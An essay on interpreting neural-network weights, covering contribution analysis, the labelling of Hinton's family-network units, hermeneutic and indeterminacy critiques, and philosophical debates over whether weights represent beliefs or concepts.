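The last factor is 1 or −1, so a positive contribution pushes the output towards its target and a negative one pushes it away. A weight of 8 from a unit with an activation of 0.02 contributes 0.16. A weight of 0.5 from a unit with an activation of 0.9 contributes 0.45, although its square in the diagram would have a sixteenth of the area of the first weight's square.

Sanger applied the method to a small version of NETtalk, the network that learned to pronounce English. The contributions formed a three-dimensional table, with an entry for each combination of output unit, hidden unit and input. Sanger took slices through the table, one output unit or one hidden unit at a time, and analyzed them with principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the few directions that account for most of the variation. A slice for an output unit shows how the contributions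 to that output are distributed across the hidden units, and a slice for a hidden unit shows which outputs it contributes to.

Unlike raw weights, contributions (a unit's activation times its outgoing weight) stay the same under two of the symmetries. Rescaling a ReLU unit multiplies its activation by α and divides its outgoing weight by α, which leaves the product unchanged, as does flipping the sign of a tanh unit. Mixing units does change the contributions. In the small linear network, the nationality output originally received everything from the nationality unit. After mixing, it receives everything from the sum unit when the person is the oldest English one and everything from the difference unit when the person is the youngest. Contributions alone also don't solve the problem of correlated inputs, since contributions of 100 and −99 are both large even though they add up to only 1.

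Shultz and Elman tried contribution analysis on networks that add hidden units as they learn. Three networks learned to judge whether the sum of two digits was greater than, less than or equal to a third number. In all three, the contributions separated the problems by answer, and the hidden unit mainly distinguished equal from unequal. On the harder task of telling apart two interlocking spirals, they found that multiplying by the sign of the target obscured part of the solution. They also pointed out that a network has no access to the target while it is computing an answer. Each contribution is computed for a particular input, so the analysis loses the main advantage of reading weights, which is that it needs no data.

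### Incoming and outgoing weights

Hinton's two diagrams of the family network show only receptive fields. A vision model from the same period shows how misleading a receptive field can be on its own. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a network to work out the curvature of a surface from its shading. *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* (Sejnowski and Lehky, 1987) describes the network more fully. It had 122 input units, 27 hidden units and 24 output units, and the output units encoded the direction and amount of curvature. After about 40,000 presentations drawn from 2,000 images, its outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct ones.

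The network's task was to measure curvature, and its training images had no sharp edges. Yet in Hinton diagrams of the hidden units, most of the receptive fields had a preferred orientation, so a bar of light at the right angle would excite the unit. They looked surprisingly like the receptive fields of neurons in the visual cortex that researchers commonly describe as edge or bar detectors, and anyone who knew that literature would have labelled the hidden units the same way.

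The projective fields, as Lehky and Sejnowski named them, showed what the units were for. Some units had strong connections to outputs for particular directions of curvature but hardly distinguished amounts of curvature. Others separated convex surfaces from concave ones, largely regardless of direction. A few, with round receptive fields, distinguished the larger of a surface's two main curvatures from the smaller. The same three types appeared in repeated training runs that started from different random weights. About 20 hidden units were enough for the best performance. Extra units developed no pattern, and removing them did not reduce performance.

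This shows that a receptive field that looks suited to detecting edges can serve another purpose, so the usual label needs further support. It does not show that cells in the cortex compute curvature. The outgoing weights were also unusually easy to interpret, because Lehky and Sejnowski had designed the output code and knew what each output unit meant. In the family network, interpreting the projective fields of the person units would first require interpreting the central layer, which Hinton left unlabelled.

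### Predicting the weights from the data

Since so many weights would do the same job, it helps to know which patterns training should produce. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derive these patterns for linear networks with two layers of weights. Their networks receive an item and must output its properties. In one example the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Both animals can move, and neither plant can. Each item also has a property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

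The theory starts from a matrix Σ of correlations between items and properties in the training data. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits Σ into a sum of simple terms:

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each term, v gives every item a score, u gives every property a score, and the singular value s measures how strongly the two sets of scores are associated. One term has positive scores for the canary and salmon, negative scores for the oak and rose, and a positive score for "can move". Saxe and colleagues call it the animal–plant dimension, though the calculation produces only the scores. Other terms separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. They have smaller singular values because they account for less of the data.

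If training begins with small random weights and proceeds slowly, and if the inputs are roughly uncorrelated, the network learns each distinction along its own S-shaped curve. The time to learn one is about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε),

where ε is its tiny starting strength and τ depends on the learning rate. With ε = 0.01, a distinction with s = 3 takes about 1.9τ and one with s = 1 takes about 4.6τ. Broad distinctions therefore come before fine ones. In between, the network makes systematic mistakes. Its prediction that a salmon can fly rises while it is learning what animals have in common, then falls once it separates birds from fish. A network with a single layer of weights learns all the distinctions at roughly the same time and never goes through this phase.

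The theory also gives the weights at the end of training:

W₁ = Q√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Q⁻¹

The data determine U, S and V, which contain the property scores, singular values and item scores respectively. Q can be any invertible matrix, so it has the same freedom as A in the small family example. Starting from small weights makes Q close to a rotation, but the random starting values determine which one. In a Hinton diagram of W₁, each hidden unit should therefore mix the animal–plant distinction with the others, in proportions that change from one run to the next, so in general no unit will represent that distinction alone.

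Saxe and colleagues confirmed this by training two networks from different small random weights. Individual units responded quite differently in the two networks, but the similarities between items' patterns of hidden activity were nearly identical. This is because a rotation preserves lengths and angles. When the networks started from large weights, the similarities also differed, although both networks still computed the same outputs.

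Multiplying the two matrices makes Q cancel, and the decomposition of W₂W₁ then recovers the distinctions. Saxe and colleagues did this with a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 features in which three categories lay buried in noise. Using the scores from the trained weights to reorder the rows and columns made three blocks visible. This is sorting after the fact, but here the theory also predicts when a category is learnable. For a category with K₀ items and K_f features, in a table of N₀ items and N_f features, the condition is

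SNR × K₀K_f / √(N₀N_f) > 1.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how much more often the features occur inside the category than elsewhere. At an SNR of 1, a category with 40 items and 40 features in this table scores about 1.26, and the network can learn it. A category with 30 of each scores 0.71, so an analyst who seems to find it in the weights has good reason to doubt the finding.

All this depends on training producing small weights. Braun and colleagues prove that when a linear network solves the task with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, the data determine its hidden activity up to a rotation or reflection. Theiss and colleagues find conditions under which a similar result holds with a nonlinear hidden layer. Requiring a network to withstand random changes to its weights also favours hidden layers that reflect the task, but requiring it to withstand noisy inputs or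 perform well on new examples does not. Performance on Hinton's four held-out questions therefore can't establish that the hidden layer is organised like the family trees.

The linear theory does not cover Hinton's network directly. A linear network could only add the effect of "Colin" to the effect of "has-father", but the right answer depends on the combination, and Saxe and colleagues say their model cannot do such context-dependent computations. If the theory did carry over to the six person units, each would probably mix nationality with generation and branch, but Hinton found units that largely kept them apart. The sigmoids may be responsible, since they act on each unit separately, but this is a guess. The calculation with y₁′ and y₂′ shows that mixed units would also have solved the task.

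## Why naming a pattern requires a prior judgement

Even for an analyst who takes Hinton's units exactly as training left them, getting from 24 black and white squares to the word "generation" requires a step that the weights alone can't settle. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The weights show which inputs a unit groups together.
2. Several labels fit the same grouping.
3. The analyst picks the label that makes sense for the task as already understood.
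4. So the label comes partly from the analyst.

The claim that naming a pattern requires a prior judgement could mean very little, or that labels come mostly from the person reading the weights. The generation unit is a good test because we know exactly which facts the network learned.

### Generation, age or row

The weights of the six person units show the grouping, because each square is close to a record of the unit's response to one person. But each unit has 24 different weights, and someone has to decide where one group ends and the next begins. The generation unit has intermediate activity levels, and Hinton concedes in a footnote that such units are "more like fuzzy sets" than clean divisions.

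The label "age" fits these people as well as "generation" does, provided that everyone in an older generation is older than everyone in a younger one. So does "row", meaning a person's row in the printed family tree, which has the grandparents at the top and the grandchildren at the bottom. Hinton uses both "age" and "generation". Before describing the trained network, he imagines one unit for the feature "old" and another that comes on when the first person is old and the relationship links people of the same age. The second unit then activates "old" for the answer. A few pages later, he calls the feature in the trained network "generation".

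Other labels sound equally reasonable but fit less well. Suppose a unit gave people one point for having children in the tree and took one away for having parents in it:

| English people | Generation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Christopher, Penelope, Andrew, Christine | Oldest | 1 |
| Victoria, James, Margaret, Charles | Middle | 0 |
| Arthur, Jennifer | Middle | −1 |
| Colin, Charlotte | Youngest | −1 |

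This "parent or child" label differs from "generation" for only four of the 24 people: Arthur, Jennifer and their Italian counterparts. Hinton reports intermediate activity for the middle generation, which favours "generation". An analyst who glanced at the diagram and tolerated a few exceptions could have accepted either label.

We can use the training data, but not the weights, to distinguish "generation" from "age" or "row". The 104 questions don't mention ages. Hinton describes the learning procedure as entirely deterministic, so the same questions and starting weights always lead to the same final weights. Making Andrew 20 years younger or printing the tree upside down would therefore leave the network unchanged, so age and row can't explain how the pattern arose, even if they describe it.

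A new person could also help distinguish the label "generation" from the label "age". If Penelope had a late third child, Edward, who was younger than his nephew Colin, he would belong with Arthur and Victoria by generation but with Colin and Charlotte by age. The existing network has no input unit for Edward, so someone would have to add one and train the network on his relationships to find out which pair his weight resembles. The word "generation" applies to any family, so it covers more than the 24 people for whom this unit has weights.

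"Generation" seems the obvious choice partly because we already know that kinship terms depend on it. In another footnote, Hinton says he chose the neutral input code to make the task difficult, by "removing all local cues that might have suggested the appropriate features". He evidently had a well-founded view of which features were appropriate, which came from knowing about families rather than from the weights.

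All three premises therefore hold for this unit, and so does the conclusion, though in a fairly mild form. Training produced the grouping, but the analyst named it and so added whatever the name implies about people outside the data.

### Harnad's hall of mirrors

Harnad makes a much stronger charge, that of a "hermeneutic hall of mirrors". People project an interpretation onto something, such as tea leaves or a dream, and then answer any challenge by reading off more of the same interpretation. This creates the illusion that what they projected is confirmation.

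An analyst might call one hidden unit "generation" and another "branch of the family", and the labels would seem to support each other because both make sense for a family tree. Harnad's objection to similar reasoning in computer science is that such interpretations "all come from the same source (the interpreter)", so one can't validate another.

Harnad, however, was writing about symbol systems, not hidden units. His paper answers Michael Dyer, who defended the view that a computer running the right program would have a mind. Such a computer is a symbol system: it manipulates tokens, such as marks on paper or holes in a tape, by rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. By definition, we can interpret a symbol system's tokens and rules in a way that makes sense throughout. So we discover nothing when a mentalistic interpretation keeps fitting, however long the exchange continues. A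 system can fit that interpretation without having a mind, just as we can interpret a simulation as a flying plane although it doesn't fly.

As a practical remedy, Harnad (1990), in *Against Computational Hermeneutics*, suggests replacing the meaningful words in a description with "squiggle-squiggle" and seeing what is left. He applies this to a passage by Eric Dietrich, who argued that a computer running the programming language Lisp treats its variables as having a meaning. After the replacement, the passage describes only a machine looking up one token and finding another.

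More of the interpretation survives this treatment in the family network. If we label the people P1 to P24 and the relationships R1 to R12, and ignore that they concern families, the questions still sort the people into three levels, of eight, 12 and four. Four of the relationships always lead to an answer one level up, four to an answer on the same level, and four to an answer one level down. Someone who knew no English could find this structure in the list of questions and then notice that one unit's weights follow the levels. They would not have the word "generation", but they would know most of what Hinton discovered about the unit.

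### Does the charge apply to trained networks?

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad argues that trained networks are not symbol systems. Their patterns of connections don't combine and recombine under a formal grammar that somebody could interpret as a whole. Their internal states can have only "isolated semantic interpretations".

This makes the charge weaker in one respect. A hidden unit may not match any label, whereas a symbol system is interpretable by definition and a reader of tea leaves can always find a meaning. Most of Hinton's 30 hidden units have no published label, and no person unit encodes sex, though Hinton seems to have expected one to.

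But an error in an isolated interpretation is also harder to detect. If someone misreads a word in a long letter, other sentences will probably stop making sense. No such conflict arises when someone misreads a single hidden unit and says nothing about the units it connects to. Harnad's charge therefore applies best to labelling units one at a time.

Christiansen and Chater (1993), in *Symbol Grounding*, observed that a network's internal patterns are non-arbitrary only in relation to its input representations, not to the things those inputs stand for. Harnad (1993), in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, agrees and goes further, calling it "a mistake to assign semantics to a feature-detector". This complaint applies to Hinton's family network, where the input unit for Colin has no connection to a person. It is one unit in a row, and Hinton has a list that pairs it with a name. The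 generation unit responds to input units like this one, which get their meaning from the list.

Harnad thinks a network that received light from real objects would be in a better position, because the category names it learned would be causally connected to the objects. But even this network would only be a "static sensory classifying device". Meaning would need a much larger system that could act on the objects it names and combine the names into statements.

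McDermott, in *Digital Computers as Red Herrings*, disputes the whole division. Neural networks are one kind of computational system, McDermott argues, so whatever gives their states meaning would work for most other kinds too. McDermott also thinks that connecting a system to the world is not hard, since even a teletype would do if someone at the other end can see. The hard part is defining "symbol" and "meaning" without mentioning an observer. A weather program refers to a storm because the meteorologists who use it find it convenient to read it that way, and McDermott would like to explain the reference instead by the right kind of causal link between storms and internal symbols.

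The disagreement matters less for the label "generation" than for the claim that a system "understands Chinese". People who label a hidden unit usually want to predict and explain what the network does, which doesn't require claiming that the unit means anything to the network. Harnad's criticism applies in full only to readers who infer that meaning from the label's usefulness.

### Sets of people instead of names

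Hinton proposed a way round this difficulty. To avoid "awkward questions" about whether the network really understands the word "old", Hinton suggests listing the people for whom the imagined "old" unit is active, instead of saying that its activity means the person is old. Each unit then corresponds to a way of dividing the people into two groups, and a good division helps to express the regularities of the domain.

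There are 8,388,607 ways to divide 24 people into two groups, and English has words for very few of them. Listing the people avoids a bias towards the divisions that have names. It also implies nothing about Edward or about families in general, since the list covers only the people the network was trained on.

The description "active for Christopher, Andrew, Penelope and Christine" is accurate but doesn't tell us why such a unit would be useful. In this case, we can explain that with lists too. If the person is on the list of the four youngest people and the relationship is on the list of four that lead upwards, the answer must be one of the 12 people on the middle list. That rules out half of the 24 candidates, whatever we call the lists. "Generation" is a convenient abbreviation for these lists and how they combine.

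The list can't pick out the regularities in the first place. Hinton is careful to say that the network's success on the four held-out questions shows that the structure it extracted agrees with "the structure which we attribute to the domain". The network is therefore being compared with our own judgement. Hinton would have liked to make the stronger claim that the training examples implicitly contain the right way to generalise and that the network found it. But that would require a theory of how one ought to generalise from a set of examples in any domain, and Hinton knew of no such theory.

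The 100 training questions don't logically imply the answers to the other four. A network could give different answers without contradicting anything it had learned. We count its answers as right because they continue the pattern as we would continue it.

Still, the network produced the answers and could easily have produced others, so the interpreter is not projecting this agreement onto it. Someone reading tea leaves, by contrast, supplies both the expectation and the result.

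### How many readings does a long text allow?

Another reply to the charge of projection is that a short message can mean almost anything, but a long one has few possible readings. Harnad accepts much of this reply. *Computation Is Just Interpretable Symbol Manipulation* (Harnad, 1994) gives the example of a system with two states, one meaning "Life is like a bagel" and the other "Life is not like a bagel". Swapping the two meanings does no harm, but if we swapped "true" and "false" throughout English, we would have to change the meaning of everything else to make the language coherent again. Harnad says that rich symbol systems generally have no second coherent reading, apart from a few special cases that logicians can prove.

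A single hidden unit is like the bagel system, while the full set of family questions is more like English. Two experiments with the questions show how well this comparison holds.

If we treat every man as a woman and every woman as a man, and swap "father" with "mother", "uncle" with "aunt", and so on, all 104 questions still have coherent answers. Colin, now a girl, has James as her mother and Victoria as her father. The questions therefore don't determine which sex is which.

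We can turn the family upside down, so that Colin and Charlotte become the oldest generation. To do this, we swap the meanings of "has-father" and "has-son", "has-mother" and "has-daughter", "husband" and "brother", and "wife" and "sister". Colin and Charlotte are now a married couple with two children, James and Victoria. James marries Jennifer, Victoria marries Arthur, and each couple has a son and a daughter. This is an ordinary family, and it fits 80 of the 104 questions.

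The second reading fails on the remaining 24 questions, which are about uncles, aunts, nephews and nieces. Under that reading, Colin's two "uncles", Arthur and Charles, are his daughter's husband and the brother of his son's wife, and no single English word covers both. If Hinton had left these four relationships out, nobody could have told from the questions alone which generation was the oldest. Including them rules out the second reading, as we would expect if the reply is right.

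Even all 104 questions do not quite rule out the upside-down family. An interpreter could invent a word, say "clanson", for any man who is a child's husband or the brother of a child's spouse. With a matching word for women, and two more for the same relationships seen from the other side, the upside-down family fits every question. We reject this reading because "uncle" is an ordinary word and "clanson" is contrived. So a longer text reduces the number of readings only for someone who already has a view about which words are reasonable.

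Codebreakers rely on the same kind of knowledge. Harnad argues that people can decipher ancient languages only because they already have a first language and experience of the world. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would go from one meaningless definition to another forever. Prior knowledge therefore seems to be what lets interpretation start, more than something that contaminates it.

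Harnad replies that the problem would remain even if a system provably had only one possible interpretation. Christiansen and Chater had taken the problem to be that an outsider could always reinterpret the symbols. For Harnad, even a unique interpretation would be in the interpreter's mind and not in the system, whereas the meaning of a person's thoughts doesn't depend on anyone else interpreting them. Harnad wants a robot that keeps picking out cats when it produces the symbol "cat", whether or not anyone reads the symbol that way, but allows that even this robot might mean nothing by it.

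This seems right, but uniqueness still has some value. If one label fits a unit and all the serious rivals fail, the analyst has learned something about the unit, even if the label comes from the analyst's language, just as a compound's name comes from the chemist's.

### Charity towards a network

Philosophers of language have studied an extreme version of the codebreaker's problem since W. V. Quine described it in 1960. A linguist arrives among people whose language has no known relatives. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "gavagai". The word might mean "rabbit", but as McGinn puts it in *Difficulties with Indeterminacy*, it might equally mean "undetached rabbit part", since wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one. Quine, Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett developed accounts of this problem, often under the name "radical interpretation". The Internet Encyclopedia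 of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the thesis of indeterminacy as the claim that there is never a single correct way to determine what speakers mean and believe.

The choice between "generation" and "age" is only partly like Quine's choice between "rabbit" and "rabbit part". In both pairs, the two things always occur together in the available cases. But Quine claims that no evidence could decide between the translations, whereas the training data show whether generation or age explains the weights. A researcher can also retrain the network from scratch with one fact changed, which no linguist can do with a speaker. The upside-down family with its invented words is a closer parallel to Quine's case, because it fits every question in the list.

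The linguist needs the principle of charity, which is roughly the assumption that the speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things. On this assumption, "gavagai" probably has something to do with the rabbit in front of everyone. Davidson held that charity is necessary, because if we interpreted most of someone's remarks as false or incoherent, we would have no reason to think they were remarks. In Lewis's version, the interpreter should credit people with the beliefs that would be reasonable given their experience. Lewis later added a preference for meanings that pick out natural properties over gerrymandered ones, which would favour "uncle" over "clanson".

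People who read weights are similarly charitable. They assume that the network solved its task in a way that is sensible by roughly human standards. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the modern form of this assumption as the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms inside networks that generalise well. They argue that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks by their internal causal processes, requires this principle.

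Davidson's defence of charity doesn't apply to neural networks, however. It depends on the idea that a creature we can't make sense of isn't speaking at all, but a network may get every answer right using features we can't make sense of.

### Do networks learn human concepts?

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, disputes the charitable assumption that networks learn human concepts. According to Freiesleben, many researchers reason that networks now do things only people could once do, that people do them by using concepts, and that the networks must therefore have learned the same concepts. The conclusion doesn't follow, because there can be several ways to do the same task.

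A network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes could rely on the overall shapes that define them, or on clues that people also use, such as shoelaces. It could also rely on fine details of woollen texture, which predict sweaters very well although people pay them little attention, or on an accident of the dataset, such as the background colour. One well-known classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the picture. Sweater and shoe networks that rely on different features might all have the same score on the test images, and an analyst who expected a network to use shoelaces could interpret any of them that way.

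There is evidence that networks learn reliable, general concepts, but also that these are not always human concepts. Engineers routinely adapt a network trained on one set of images to another task with little new data, which would hardly work if the network had learned only features peculiar to the first set. However, a change to an image too small for people to notice can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Freiesleben follows earlier work in concluding that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that there are many more useful concepts that people don't use than ones they do.

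Searching a network for human concepts is poorly suited to finding concepts that people don't have. One method Freiesleben discusses, testing with concept activation vectors, starts with examples that people choose, such as pictures of basketballs. It then finds a direction in the network's activations that separates these from other pictures. If the basketballs are the only orange objects in all the pictures, the direction may represent "orange" instead. And if the network relies on something people have no word for, nobody will think to collect examples of it.

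Freiesleben proposes a stricter test for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active for instances of the concept, and removing or altering it must change the network's predictions in the way that losing the concept would. Hinton's generation unit meets the first requirement, but the 1986 paper reports no attempt to remove it. The analyst must still use judgement to choose the concept, but that choice can then fail the test.

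The family network is relatively easy to interpret charitably. Its inputs contain no textures or backgrounds, so it had far fewer shortcuts than an image classifier does. That is a reason to trust the label "generation" and not to expect larger networks to be as easy to label.

### Pictures are already interpretations

An analyst's expectations can affect a reading before anyone proposes a label. Offert (2017) argues in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* that understanding a network intuitively requires making it visible, which already involves two rounds of interpretation. The first reduces a space of many dimensions to the two or three that people can picture. The second is regularisation, which here means adding constraints that push the picture towards something recognisable.

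Offert's main example of regularisation is activation maximisation, in which a program adjusts an image until it excites a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Without constraints, the result is often noise, so researchers add a preference for natural-looking images. The dog faces and car wheels they then see come from both the unit and this preference.

Offert also doubts that a network's internal states correspond to anything we have words for, and cites a project by Gabriel Goh as an example. Goh took a classifier that Yahoo had published for detecting pornographic images and generated pictures that it would rate as least pornographic. They looked like hills and streams. Not being pornographic is hardly a concept in its own right, since it applies to a tax form as much as to a meadow. Goh concluded that the landscapes most likely came from the negative examples in the training data. Someone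 who saw only the pictures might have thought that the network had learned a concept of pastoral beauty.

The same thing can happen with the black squares in a Hinton diagram. In the nationality unit, the opposite of "English" is "Italian" only because Hinton's data contain no third country.

Offert wrote about networks with very large numbers of dimensions, and only part of the argument applies to a Hinton diagram of the person weights. The diagram has a square for every weight, so it needs no dimensionality reduction. Regularisation has a counterpart in weight decay, but decay changed the network itself, and the diagram shows that network accurately. A constraint on activation maximisation changes only the picture, which is a more serious problem for anyone who takes the picture as evidence. Where people need an intuitive view, Offert advises showing many images rather than presenting a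 single one as the content of an internal state.

### When expectations do harm

If every reading starts from expectations, we can't object to a particular reading merely because it did. Scholars of textual interpretation recognized this long ago. Friedrich Schleiermacher, who lectured on hermeneutics in the early nineteenth century, advised reading the whole work quickly before studying its parts closely, then using the close study to correct the first impression. Hans-Georg Gadamer argued in *Truth and Method* (1960) that readers always project a meaning onto a text from the start. They discover they were wrong when a later passage doesn't fit, and good readers then revise the meaning they projected.

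Reading weights involves a similar circle of part and whole. "Generation" is a sensible label for one unit only if later layers use generation to work out the answer, but Hinton's account of the later layers depends on the labels given to the earlier ones. Hinton describes a comparable process in chemistry. Chemists needed terms such as "acid", "salt" and "base" before they could state laws about them, and they then used apparent exceptions to the laws to improve the definitions. This reasoning is also circular, but chemists check it against new experiments each time they revise the definitions.

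An analyst's expectations are harmless when they only suggest a label and something else determines whether to keep it. For example, Hinton was surprised to find no unit for sex, which shows that the weights could contradict an expectation. Expectations do harm when they also determine the result. This happens if the analyst treats a label as confirmed because it sounds right for the task, or supports one label with another that came from the same guess. It also happens if the standard for a match is so loose that some label would nearly always pass.

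Loose standards for labelling units are a danger. Freiesleben criticises network dissection, which compares the parts of an image that excite a unit with the parts that people have marked as showing some concept. Its developers counted a unit as a detector for the concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the combined area, and even their best examples reached only about 30%. Matches became rarer when the developers rotated the axes of the layer, so they were not pure chance. But a unit that passes a 4% threshold for one concept could well fit a different label.

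Allowing exceptions makes it much easier for a meaningless unit to match a label by chance. Suppose a unit sorts Hinton's 24 people into two groups at random, with even odds for each person. The chance that its groups exactly match a given two-way label, such as English and Italian, is about one in 8.4 million. If the analyst allows up to four exceptions, the chance rises to about one in 650. If the analyst then tries 50 such labels on each of six units, those 300 attempts will produce about one false match for every two networks. A match with four exceptions would be much better evidence if the analyst had written down one label for one unit beforehand.

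## Whether weights represent, and what they tell us about minds

Anyone who calls a hidden unit a "generation unit" assumes that it and its weights represent something. Psychologists who treat the network as a model of human thought also assume that people's minds work similarly. Philosophers and psychologists have challenged both assumptions, and one challenge to the first assumption used a network even smaller than Hinton's.

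### Seventeen propositions in one set of weights

In everyday life we explain what people do by their beliefs, and we treat those beliefs as separate things. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, give the example of Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. We also assume that one belief can lead to a conclusion or action while another plays no part. Suppose a butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs, and he may use either belief, or both, to conclude that the butler is lying. Ramsey and colleagues call this picture of belief propositional modularity.

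They then trained two networks that seem to store information differently. Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each input is a proposition written as 16 binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for the feature, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. An output near 1 means true and one near 0 means false. They trained Network A on ten true propositions and six false ones until its outputs were above 0.9 for the true ones and below 0.1 for the false ones. They trained Network B the same way but added one more true proposition, "Fish have eggs".

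Ramsey and colleagues argue that no part of Network A stores "Dogs have fur" and no part of Network B stores the extra proposition. Each answer depends on many weights, each of which contributes to many answers, and the weights of the two networks differ throughout. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur caused a particular output, as we might ask about Clouseau's belief that the hotel is closed.

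They argue that if human memory works like these networks, then nothing in our heads corresponds to beliefs as we ordinarily think of them. Beliefs would then not exist, just as phlogiston, a substance chemists once used to explain burning, does not exist. They do not argue that memory does work this way.

The differences between the two networks are weaker evidence than they seem, because two networks trained on identical propositions would also differ throughout if they started from different random weights.

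The input codes also reveal something about the 17th proposition. "Fish have eggs" is 11110000 11001000, and it is the only one of the 17 that turns on the ninth and tenth input units. The eight weights from those two units to the hidden units therefore have no effect on the other 16 answers. "Fish have legs", which the network counts as false, is 11110000 00111100. For each hidden unit, we could change the weights from units 9 and 10 so that

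w₉ + w₁₀ = w₁₁ + w₁₂ + w₁₄.

The two propositions would then produce identical hidden activity, so Network B would classify "Fish have eggs" as false while its outputs for the other 16 propositions stayed the same, which is close to what happened to Henry.

This doesn't mean that the eight weights alone store the proposition, since they would also affect "Dogs have eggs", and the original answer depended on other weights and biases that many propositions share. None of the other 16 propositions has an input unit to itself, so the method works only because of how the researchers coded "eggs". Still, the example shows that weights that look thoroughly mixed can be partly separable, and that finding the separation may require knowing the input code. Ramsey and colleagues concede that a hidden system of separate storage might exist and would seriously undermine their argument, but they think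 critics have to show that it is likely.

The codes also leave it unclear what Network A learned. It correctly judged two propositions outside its training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which Ramsey and colleagues present as evidence that it can generalise. But a network that only counted the 1s in each feature's code would also have passed both tests. In all 16 training propositions, a feature is true of dogs or cats exactly when its code has at least four 1s, and true of fish exactly when its code has two.

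### Could the beliefs be somewhere else?

Some critics suggested looking for the beliefs in the activations instead. When the input is "Dogs have fur", the four hidden units of Network A produce the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12), which could be the network's belief that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last, while an activation pattern exists only while the network is processing that input. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it. Other critics proposed that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. The reply is that these dispositions all depend on the same weights, so one can't be active while another is inactive.

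Forster and Saidel (1994) attack this last step in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*. They take the argument to assume that when the units and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation encoded in them is active too, and they offer a concrete counterexample. Even Network A gives some reason to doubt the assumption, because a weight has no effect when its sending unit is off. "Fish have scales" uses 24 of the weights from the input units to the hidden units, and 16 of these have no effect when the input is "Dogs have fur". The separation is only partial, since the two propositions share the other eight weights and all the weights to the output unit.

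Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects to inferring from neural networks that people have no beliefs. A theory of the brain might never mention beliefs and still not show that people lack them. Similarly, quantum physics doesn't vindicate our ordinary idea of tables and chairs, but we don't conclude that there are none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another objection, that networks like these, in which signals travel only forwards, are too weak to explain even short-term memory.

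The question has come up again with modern networks. According to Tsvetkov's *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, the philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2025 that researchers should try to describe network states as attitudes to propositions, including beliefs, desires and subjective probabilities.

### Weights that resemble their inputs

Ramsey (1997) argued that we gain nothing by calling weights representations, because no particular weight corresponds to a particular command or step in the computation. In *How do Connectionist Networks Compute?* (2005), O'Brien and Opie reply by looking together at all the weights coming into a hidden unit, which they call a "fan-in" (the same thing as a receptive field).

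On one account, weights can represent through structural resemblance, which means that relations among their states match relations among the states of what they represent. A mercury thermometer represents temperature in this way because its column is longer at higher temperatures, although a length is nothing like a temperature.

O'Brien and Opie tested this idea on networks that name colours. Each input was a reflectance spectrum, which records how much light a coloured card reflects at 61 wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres. The networks had three hidden units and, in the full task, five output units for red, green, blue, yellow and purple. O'Brien and Opie trained 20 networks to nearly 100% accuracy and compared the incoming weights of all 190 pairs. The correlations were scattered around zero. Part of the reason may be that matching units were in different positions in different networks.

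They then trained a series of networks on about 25 spectra each of red, green and blue, and plotted each hidden unit's incoming weights in order of wavelength. In the network they show as typical, one hidden unit's curve resembles the average red spectrum, another's the average green and the third's the average blue.

O'Brien and Opie argue that this resemblance explains how the network works. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum, which is also a standard measure of how well two lists of numbers match. In an invented example, a "red" unit has weights of 0, 1 and 3 for short, medium and long wavelengths. A red card with reflectances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 gives a total of 2.6, while a blue card with the same numbers in reverse order gives only 0.5. But the total also depends on brightness. A white card that reflects 0.8 at every wavelength gives 3.2, more than the red card, so one unit's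 total isn't enough to identify a colour.

How surprising is the resemblance? Backpropagation changes each incoming weight in proportion to the input on that connection. If δ is the rate at which the error changes with the hidden unit's total input, then after plain backpropagation the weights into that unit are

w = w(start) − ε Σ δx,

where x is the list of inputs for an example and the sum covers every training step. The learned part of the weights is therefore always some mixture of the training spectra. A network trained on the same spectra with randomly assigned colour names would also end up with weights made from spectra. It is more informative that each unit matched one colour, since the mixture could easily have been a difference between two colours. But O'Brien and Opie judge the match by looking at the curves, and having exactly three hidden units for three colours may have encouraged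 it.

Still, the case for representation is stronger here than for tree rings. The shape of a fan-in determines how its hidden unit responds, and the network depends on those responses to name colours. It is reasonable to say that these weights represent a typical red spectrum.

That resemblance doesn't restore separate beliefs, because an average spectrum is not a proposition. The resemblance may also depend on the inputs being measurements of the world. In Network A, the code for "dogs" is an arbitrary string of digits, so the incoming weights could resemble the code but not the animals.

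### From a network to a theory of the mind

A network might represent colours without revealing anything about how people see them. In *Networks and Theories*, McCloskey (1991) argues that we should not regard connectionist networks as theories of cognition, or even as simulations of theories, although they may help researchers develop theories. A network can match human performance for reasons unrelated to its builders' hypothesis, such as the number of units or how the output is scored. Until someone works out how the network produces its answers, researchers have to explain both the network and the mind.

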